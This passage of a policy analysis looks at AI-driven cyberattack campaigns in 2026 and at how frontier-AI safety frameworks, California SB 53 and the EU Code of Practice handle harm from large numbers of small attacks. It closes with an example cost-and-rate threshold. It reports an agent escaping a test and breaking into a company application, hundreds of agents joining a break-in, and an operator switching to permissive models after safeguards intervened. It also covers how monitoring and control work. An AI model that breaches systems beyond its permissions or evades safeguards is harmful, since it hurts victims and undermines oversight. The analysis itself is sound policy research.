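The login attempts had even less effect, despite their speed. ABC News' *What is ARTEX* reports that the tool reached 2,900 attempts a minute. At that rate, it would have made all 111,000 of the day's attempts in under 40 minutes.

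VAPOR PANDA's campaign targeted about 18 organizations a day, while the extortion campaign of 2025 may have affected roughly 17 in a month. But CrowdStrike confirmed further activity inside only nine of VAPOR PANDA's targets, or 0.8 a day, which is not far above the extortionist's 0.6. The comparison is rough because confirmed cases are a minimum. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports about 140 breached targets, perhaps because it counts an earlier stage of the attack.

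Reports of the largest supply-chain attack of the period, on customers of the backup service ConnectWise, are similarly confused. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that the attack enabled access to more than 2,250 customer systems, whereas Microsoft counted attempted sign-ins to more than 2,250. Readers can easily mistake the number of systems that an attacker tried to enter, or could have entered, for the number of victims.

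These cases also show persistence. Shivam's *ARTEX explained* reports that CERT-EU, which protects the European Union's institutions, noted that ARTEX can work through long sequences of attempts without the limits of manual testing. Amazon found a campaign that stole access keys for AI models and used them to pay for the search for more keys. Such an operation can cover its own computing costs, which is one of the abilities in OpenAI's category for autonomous replication, but people had set this one up and the models did not have to maintain themselves.

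A large group of agents can cause an incident without a human attacker. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, for example, about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated the break-in in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### Models outside the three companies' frameworks

Most of the attackers whose databases Check Point examined used Chinese models, especially cheap ones from DeepSeek. The thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not apply to those models, so better-worded thresholds would not have triggered safeguards on them. Three of the ten installations had American models configured. Check Point saw safeguards intervene only with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and the operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models.

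An attacker did use Claude, alongside ARTEX, against South Korean financial institutions, according to CrowdStrike findings reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*. The FBI says that attacks of this kind in South Korea exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. Anthropic had no cyber capability threshold at the time.

DeepSeek's popularity among attackers also suggests that these attacks did not require the most skilled model available. If they had, attackers would have had more reason to accept that model's price and safeguards. They seem to have preferred a cheap model that was good enough and complied with their requests.

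### How much attacks increased

The largest reported increase was in Japan, where companies must report leaks of personal data within three to five days of discovering them. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*, the country's data protection regulator received 2,094 reports between 1 April and 16 October 2026, 830 of them in the last 16 days. Jiji Press' *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April* gives the monthly totals from July.

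| Period in 2026 | Reports | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April to June | 514 | 5.6 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1 to 16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate in October was about nine times the spring rate and five times September's. The leaks since April covered 260 million personal records, more than twice Japan's population, which means many people must appear more than once. The figures exclude financial and telecommunications companies.

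It is much harder to say how much of this increase AI caused. *Double Trouble* says only that many of the breaches "are thought to" involve AI, and Jiji Press' *Japan Firms Increasingly Targeted by Cyberattacks* says that AI "may be contributing". A single break-in at a cloud provider can also add 200 reports if it affects 200 of the provider's customers. The reporting deadline runs from the day a company discovers a break-in, so some of October's reports may describe older break-ins that companies found only when they started looking.

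The MM Research Institute separately counted 193 incidents in October, 138% more than in September, according to TRT Haber's *Financial Times: Japon şirketlerine yönelik veri ihlalleri artış gösteriyor*, which relays a Financial Times story. That increase, to about 2.4 times the September count, was smaller than the fivefold jump in the regulator's daily rate.

The same story reports an analyst's estimate that Japan had about half as many incidents per person as the United States from January to September but 43% more in October. Attackers could use ARTEX in both countries, so the tool alone doesn't explain why Japan suddenly overtook the United States. Attackers may have chosen to concentrate on Japan, or found weaknesses common among its companies.

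British figures show that the number and severity of attacks can change separately. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* reports that the NCSC supported 337 incidents in the year to August 2026, of which 80 were nationally significant. Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four 'nationally significant' cyber attacks every week* gives figures of 429 and 204 for the previous year. The NCSC may have changed how it selects or classifies incidents, and the later period ended just before the autumn rise. Still, the counts don't show that the most serious attacks were already increasing.

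The NCSC had forecast that by 2027 AI would almost certainly increase the volume of attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. The rise in attacks after ARTEX appeared fits that forecast, although a free tool, cheap models and attackers copying one another could all have contributed.

### More attacks without new methods

The autumn attacks are good evidence that harm can grow while the methods stay the same. The security researcher Florian Roth explains why in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). Skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, so everyone else faced simple automated scans. AI agents are cheap enough to closely examine a small organization's forgotten websites and old software, so obscurity no longer offers much protection.

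A threshold based on whether a model can match an expert would miss this change. The agents only had to do ordinary work on targets that no specialist had time for, so they did not need to be better than the specialists who attack banks. OpenAI's High threshold mentions scaling, but one of the two routes it names requires "reasonably hardened" targets, and many of the victims that autumn had weak passwords or exposed systems.

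Google DeepMind's discarded 2024 autonomy threshold would have come closest to covering these attacks, since its wording about automating opportunistic attacks on weak targets almost describes the ARTEX campaigns. Even that threshold might not have applied, because the operators of the more successful campaigns still checked progress or made important decisions.

However, a method the security industry already knows can still be new to the person using it. The FBI says that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, which is uplift in the usual sense. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, argues that an attacker's apparent sophistication no longer shows how dangerous they are.

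Suppose that 100 skilled attackers each ran two campaigns a month and now run ten, while 400 beginners who previously couldn't run any now run one each. The monthly total rises from 200 to 1,400, with two thirds of the increase coming from the skilled attackers and a third from the beginners. A threshold about novices could capture the beginners' share. None of the published counts separates the two groups, so "volume without new skill" describes the methods better than the attackers, some of whom may be newly capable beginners.

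The known damage was also far below the level that the frameworks address. Malicious cyber activity of all kinds costs British organizations almost $20 billion a year, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. If AI doubled that cost, the increase would be about a tenth of $200 billion, the lower end of OpenAI's range. Ten countries with the same increase would together reach that figure only if OpenAI added up losses from thousands of separate attacks and several companies' models.

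Financial losses may understate some of the harm. Hindustan Times reports that US officials suspect attackers linked to China used ARTEX to enter an unclassified CIA system and an FBI database of warrants and background checks. The extent of those intrusions is unclear, US agencies have not publicly confirmed China's involvement, and China denies it. A serious intelligence loss could matter a great deal without killing anyone or costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

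Ordinary defenses would probably have stopped many of the attacks. The NCSC traced the weaknesses to years of neglected maintenance and said basic security still works, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. For example, a researcher's ARTEX agent escaped from a test and accidentally broke into an internal sales application at the software company WorkOS. The application was reachable from the internet and accepted a predictable password-like key.

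But organizations have known about these defenses for years and many still don't use them. The security company GitGuardian found that about 64% of the working keys it discovered in public code in 2022 still worked four years later. When attackers had little time to look for such keys, a small company might leave one exposed without anyone exploiting it. Agents that can search continuously make that much less likely, even if they never become more skilled.

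## Where the frameworks handle quantity outside their thresholds

Outside its thresholds, a company decides how much harm counts as severe and which dangers to track, monitors users after release and reports to regulators. Several of these steps take scale into account, so a company could argue that its thresholds don't need to mention quantity. But most of the safeguards begin only after a model has crossed a threshold based mainly on skill, and California's law counts only the harm from a single incident.

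### Whether separate harms add up

OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It does not specify whether harm from separate events counts together toward that bar, so an evaluator could add it up. If each successful attack costs its victim $1 million, 100,000 successful attacks would cause $100 billion in damage.

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, "arising from a single incident". Each of the 100,000 attacks would do only a thousandth of the damage needed to reach the $1 billion threshold. If each is a separate incident, the law does not add their losses together, even though the total would be a hundred times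 the threshold.

The statute does not define "incident", so it is unclear when losses from separate break-ins would be added together. A worm that spreads through 100,000 companies by itself is probably one incident. A gang that breaks into just over a thousand companies overnight from the same server might also have caused only one, and if each company lost $1 million, the total would exceed $1 billion. But it would be very hard to describe a year of attacks by hundreds of unrelated gangs as a single incident, even if they all used the same model.

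The law also covers only cases in which the model provides "expert-level assistance" with a weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or commits a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight. The first condition makes expert equivalence a legal criterion. The last could exclude many of the campaigns of autumn 2026, because people still supervised the agents.

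One practical argument for the single-incident rule is that a developer can investigate one event and find out whether its model contributed, which would be close to impossible for 100,000 attacks by unrelated criminals. But the rule also affects what the state learns, because developers have to report "critical safety incidents", which include harm from a catastrophic risk but not an ordinary $1 million theft. From 2027 California will publish aggregated information about the incidents it reviews, and this could leave out small attacks, however many there are.

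The companies do not have to adopt this limit in their own policies. Anthropic explicitly declines to use a statutory definition of catastrophic risk in its RSP, although the harms it has in mind are much larger than those in California's definition. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI repeats California's figures but introduces them with the word "including", so it can consider other severe harms.

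### OpenAI's five criteria

Before OpenAI writes a threshold for a capability, it decides whether to make the capability a Tracked Category. The risk must meet five criteria, most of which allow for harm that comes from quantity.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Effect on harm from many small attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the capability to severe harm | Someone has to explain how the attacks reach a severe total |
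| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Tests of one attempt may not be enough |
| Severe | A plausible threat model that leads to severe harm | Attacks can qualify if OpenAI adds up their losses |
| Net new | An outcome that existing tools could not produce at that scale, by that actor or for that cost | A familiar crime can qualify if it becomes much larger or cheaper |
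| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel immediately once it happens, or that no feasible measure can prevent or repair | Slow losses may not qualify |

Telephone fraud illustrates the fourth criterion. Suppose that in 2021 a criminal company with 500 callers could phone 50,000 people a day. If a model lets the same company phone five million a day, the scale is new. If it lets one person make 50,000 calls a day for $500, the scale is the same, but the actor and the cost are new. Neither case requires more persuasive calls.

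The fifth criterion is more of an obstacle. If 100,000 companies each lose $1 million over a weekend, the severe harm is immediate. If the same losses are spread over two years, with about 137 companies hit each day, each victim feels the loss at once, but the total becomes severe only gradually. Banks, police and software companies would also have time to respond. A strict reader could therefore exclude the slower campaign.

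OpenAI does not seem to apply the criterion that strictly to cyberattacks, which it tracks partly because their volume might grow. Its decision to remove persuasion from the framework is less reassuring. OpenAI explained that the risks of persuasion did not fit its criteria and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. It did not say which criterion they failed, but influence that builds up across millions of conversations could easily fail the fifth.

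A risk that meets all five criteria also won't necessarily get a threshold that accounts for quantity. For example, OpenAI could decide to track telephone fraud because of its new scale, then base the threshold on whether a model can deceive one careful person.

### Safeguards that depend on scale

Once a model reaches High, OpenAI must show that it has addressed each plausible route to severe harm. One way is to argue that its monitors will stop malicious users before they reach an "unacceptable scale of harm". OpenAI gives no figure for that scale, but the approach suits harm from quantity well, because ten thousand suspicious requests from one customer are much harder to explain innocently than a single request, which might come from a student or a security researcher.

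An attacker can respond by spreading the work across many accounts. If OpenAI blocked an account after 50 suspicious requests, someone with 1,000 accounts could still make about 50,000. OpenAI's suggested safeguards include monitoring aggregate patterns of use, limiting the rate of requests and checking identities so that people it has banned can't open new accounts at scale. It also proposes testing whether a red-teamer can create a certain number of accounts without detection. These safeguards don't help if the attacker has stolen the weights and runs the model elsewhere.

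Monitoring also has to keep up with the agents. In August 2026, OpenAI described a monitoring system for its own research that aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. A thousand agents that each take one action a minute could take 60,000 actions in that hour. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring needs about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers, so a company that runs ten times as many agents will need roughly ten times as much computing power for monitoring.

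Google accounts for volume by considering the scope of a deployment when it assesses the risk that remains after safeguards. It notes that a small, private release may be substantially less dangerous than a large or public one. For example, Google might accept weaker filters on a model for 20 vetted researchers than on one for 20 million customers. It can also consider how often people have tried to misuse comparable models and how serious the incidents were.

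One of Anthropic's reporting duties depends on how it uses a model. Its Risk Reports must cover any internal model that it deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research", even if the model has not crossed the threshold for automated research. But the words "fully autonomous" could limit this duty considerably. Anthropic's 30,000 or so internal agents might not trigger it, because Claude had not reached full autonomy in any measured area of research. However, Anthropic must also report on internal models that it thinks pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones.

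California goes somewhat further on internal use, requiring large developers to describe how they review risks before using a model extensively inside the company. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. The duty covers more than autonomous research, but the assessments still concern catastrophic risk, which is limited to single incidents.

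### What happens below the thresholds

Most of these safeguards begin only after a model reaches a capability threshold, so they don't address the problem of a mediocre model that makes many attempts. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misuse only at High or Critical, and Google considers the scope of a deployment, including the number of users, only after a model has reached a capability level.

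OpenAI's requirement for internal monitoring has a similar trigger. It applies to reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as Sol. After deciding that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, OpenAI extended the requirement to all other use of Astra with tools. Running many more copies of a weaker model does not by itself trigger these requirements.

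A drop in price shows the gap most clearly. Suppose a model is below High and succeeds in one attack out of 1,000, and each attempt costs $10. A criminal with $10,000 can make 1,000 attempts and expect one success. The company then distills the model by training a smaller one to imitate it. The new model is no more skilled, but each attempt costs 10 cents, so the same criminal can make 100,000 attempts and expect 100 successes.

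OpenAI says a model distilled from one below its High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant increase in capability. Google requires a new assessment of a later version only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and the change could undermine the case that the risk is acceptable. A model that became a hundred times cheaper without becoming more skilled would not obviously meet either company's conditions.

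The companies do more than their frameworks require. OpenAI notes that its wider safety work covers many harms below its bar for severity, and Anthropic and Google have separate rules for ordinary misuse. Anthropic found and investigated the two large campaigns of 2025 even though its RSP had no cyber threshold, which is the best evidence for the view that thresholds don't need to mention quantity. But neither OpenAI nor Google promises in its framework to strengthen safeguards when a model below every threshold is used more.

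### What the EU's code counts

European rules give quantity a larger role. According to its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission can designate an AI model as posing systemic risk partly because of its number of users or its scalability. A popular model can therefore come under stricter rules even if it is not among the largest. California's definition of a frontier model instead depends on the computing power used to train it.

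Companies can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues (2025) led the working groups for its safety chapter. Their list of possible sources of risk includes a model's scalability (for example, through parallel operation), its number of users, and the number of malicious actors who might misuse it. They also ask companies to consider whether a risk grows with a model's reach and whether the risk could develop faster than people can respond.

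The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* also requires companies to schedule lighter evaluations at suitable trigger points, which they can define by user access or by the amount of computing power a model uses when it runs. If a model's use has changed materially and this undermines the case that its risks are acceptable, the company must update its report to the EU's AI Office. A company could well have to update its report for the cheap distilled model if the price cut changed how people used it.

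The Code treats parallel operation, in which many copies of a model work at once, as a source of risk. Its security rules deal with stored copies, requiring companies to keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights of an unreleased model. The register helps prevent theft but would not measure how much work the model does, since one stored copy of the weights can support many running agents.

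But the Code does not require companies to include any of these quantities in a threshold. Companies must define risk tiers, which serve the same purpose as capability thresholds, in terms of what a model can do, and they may add estimates of risk or other suitable measures. They must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but a label such as "moderate" is enough. A company could therefore comply without publishing an assumed number of attacks.

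In its Frontier Governance Framework, which is also its public summary for the Code, OpenAI writes that its cyber tiers incorporate risk estimates and that it considers the scale and probability of harm when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. The tiers contain no numbers. Tier 2 repeats the High threshold about bottlenecks and gives scaling the volume of attacks as an example.

OpenAI's lowest level, Tier 1, covers help with known methods of attack, with "coordinated campaigns affecting multiple organizations" as a listed example. A model that helped a gang attack 200 organizations with familiar tools could therefore fit Tier 1 if it didn't also remove a bottleneck. Tier 1 overlaps with the tier above it, and the number of organizations attacked does not determine which one applies.

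OpenAI believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing before release for risks such as influence operations. This makes sense for harm that depends on reach, because OpenAI can see how many accounts are spreading the same message but cannot predict that number from a test with a few hundred volunteers. Its public framework has no tiers for manipulation, so outsiders cannot tell how large a campaign would have to be before OpenAI changed its safeguards.

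| Provision | What it takes into account | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring of users | Scale of harm and patterns across accounts | The model reaches High or Critical |
| Google's assessment of remaining risk | Size of the release and history of misuse | The model reaches a capability level |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Large-scale, fully autonomous research | No threshold |
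| California's internal-use summaries | Extensive internal use | The developer is large and has a frontier model |
| The EU's reassessment rules | Users, computing power and changes in use | The law treats the model as a systemic risk |

The last three rows are exceptions to the gap, but they mostly lead to reports and assessments rather than particular safeguards. A signatory to the Code must still add safeguards or withhold the model if it concludes that the risk is unacceptable, so a change in use can lead to either step if the company's own criteria cover it.

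### The case for leaving quantity out

The best argument for thresholds based on skill is that a company can test skill before release. It can give a model a task, see whether the model succeeds and add safeguards before anyone outside has access. It can't observe in advance how many people will use the model, what they will attempt or how much computing power they will buy. A threshold based on actual attacks, such as a doubling of losses, would be reached too late to prevent those attacks.

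Simple measures of quantity would also pick out the wrong models. The model with the most users or the most running copies may be used almost entirely to summarize emails. Counting attacks would be better, but if a free tool such as ARTEX doubled the number of attacks, it wouldn't be clear which company's model had crossed the threshold.

These arguments are good reasons not to wait for harm to occur, but weaker reasons not to measure how much harm a model could do with a given budget. A company knows its own prices and can run a thousand copies in a test. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* already calls for evaluators to have enough computing power for long runs and parallel work, and to be as good as realistic attackers at getting results from the model. Evaluators could report successes per dollar along with the hardest task the model completed.

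How many attackers there will be is a separate question, which a company can't answer by testing a model. The company could leave that number out of the threshold and explain its assumption about it alongside the threshold, or it could estimate the number openly.

### Estimating the total harm

A probabilistic model of cyber risk can include the number of attackers. Experts estimate a range for each step between the AI model and the damage, and a computer draws values from those ranges thousands of times to show how likely different totals of damage are. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* accepts probability distributions of this kind as estimates of systemic risk. The ranges below are an invented example of what a company might estimate for attacks that would not happen without its model.

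| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups that use the model | 100 | 2,000 |
| Additional attempts per group per year | 200 | 5,000 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.5% | 2% |
| Loss per success | $100,000 | $1 million |

Multiplying the low values gives a yearly loss of $10 million, and multiplying the high values gives $200 billion. Neither extreme is likely, because all four values would have to fall at the same end of their ranges. If each range covers the middle 90% of possibilities, and the four values are independent and lognormally distributed (their logarithms follow a bell curve), the median loss is about $1.4 billion, with a 90% range from about $110 million to $19 billion. Under these assumptions, the chance that losses exceed $100 billion is about 0.3%.

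A company could set its threshold at a 1% chance that a model adds more than $100 billion in losses in a year. The invented model falls below that. But if cheaper computing let each group make ten times as many attempts, each with the same chance of success, the probability would rise to about 11%, well above the threshold. This wording passes the quantity test and gives outsiders specific assumptions to dispute.

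The answer depends on guesses, because nobody knows how many criminal groups would use a new model. The values may also not be independent. Richer groups might make more attempts and choose richer victims, which would make extreme totals more likely. A company could also choose ranges that keep its answer just below 1%. Published ranges would improve Google's misuse thresholds too.

### A sample threshold with a cost and a rate

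A threshold that measures only what the model can achieve would need fewer guesses. For cyberattacks, it might read:

> Using tools a criminal group could realistically obtain, the model can break into at least 100 separate organizations with ordinary defenses in a month, at an average cost under $2,000 per success and with at most 40 hours of human work in total.

The group may run as many copies as the cost limit allows. If one copy breaks into five organizations a month, 20 equally skilled copies might break into 100. People may still direct the work, but 40 hours spread over 100 break-ins leaves them an average of only 24 minutes for each. The threshold therefore covers many attackers who supervise their agents, whom a rule requiring full automation would exclude.

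To measure it, a company could build 600 practice networks like those of clinics, schools and small businesses. Some would have weak passwords or old software, others would be well maintained, and all would have the usual defenses of such organizations. Testers would run the model against them for 30 days and count each network once. The cost would include failed attempts, equipment and the testers' time.

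Suppose the model breaks into 120 of the 600 networks and the test costs $180,000, an average of $1,500 per success. Because the testers could by chance have built easier or harder networks, the 95% range is about 101 to 139 successes, or roughly $1,300 to $1,800 per success. The model meets the threshold throughout that range. A test with 60 networks, 12 successes and the same average cost would give a range of about $1,000 to $3,000, which is too wide to show whether the model meets the threshold.

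A company would still need to justify the numbers. At $1 million per success, a group with 1,200 successes a year would do $1.2 billion of damage, so about 83 such groups would do $100 billion. If the average loss were $50,000, reaching that total would take about 1,670 groups. A company that doubted so many groups could exist would need to set a higher rate or accept that its threshold addresses harms below OpenAI's current bar.

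Such a threshold could fail if the practice networks were easier than real ones or the model had seen similar networks in training. The rate might also drop after the first week of a real campaign, because victims would warn one another and fix the same flaw. A company that wanted to stay below the threshold could build unusually secure practice networks or give the model poor tools, which is a good reason to let an independent evaluator design the test.

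The result would also go out of date. If the cost of running the model fell by half, a model that had missed the limit at $3,000 per success might meet it at $1,500. The company would have to repeat at least the cost calculation after every large price cut, and the whole test when better attack tools appeared. This would be inconvenient but justified, because the danger would have changed.

Another problem is that many models might meet the threshold at once. If a free model can already break into 100 small organizations a month for less than $2,000 each, restricting one company's model may do little to reduce attacks, while making it harder for security teams to test their own networks. The company could count its model as meeting the threshold only if it makes break-ins substantially cheaper than free models do. But then each new free model would make the threshold harder to meet, and attacks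 could keep increasing without triggering it as long as no single developer was far ahead.

The threshold would also miss rare, expensive attacks. A model that could shut down a national power grid once, at a cost of $5 million, would fall far short of 100 successes a month. So a company would have to use a threshold like this alongside the ones based on skill.
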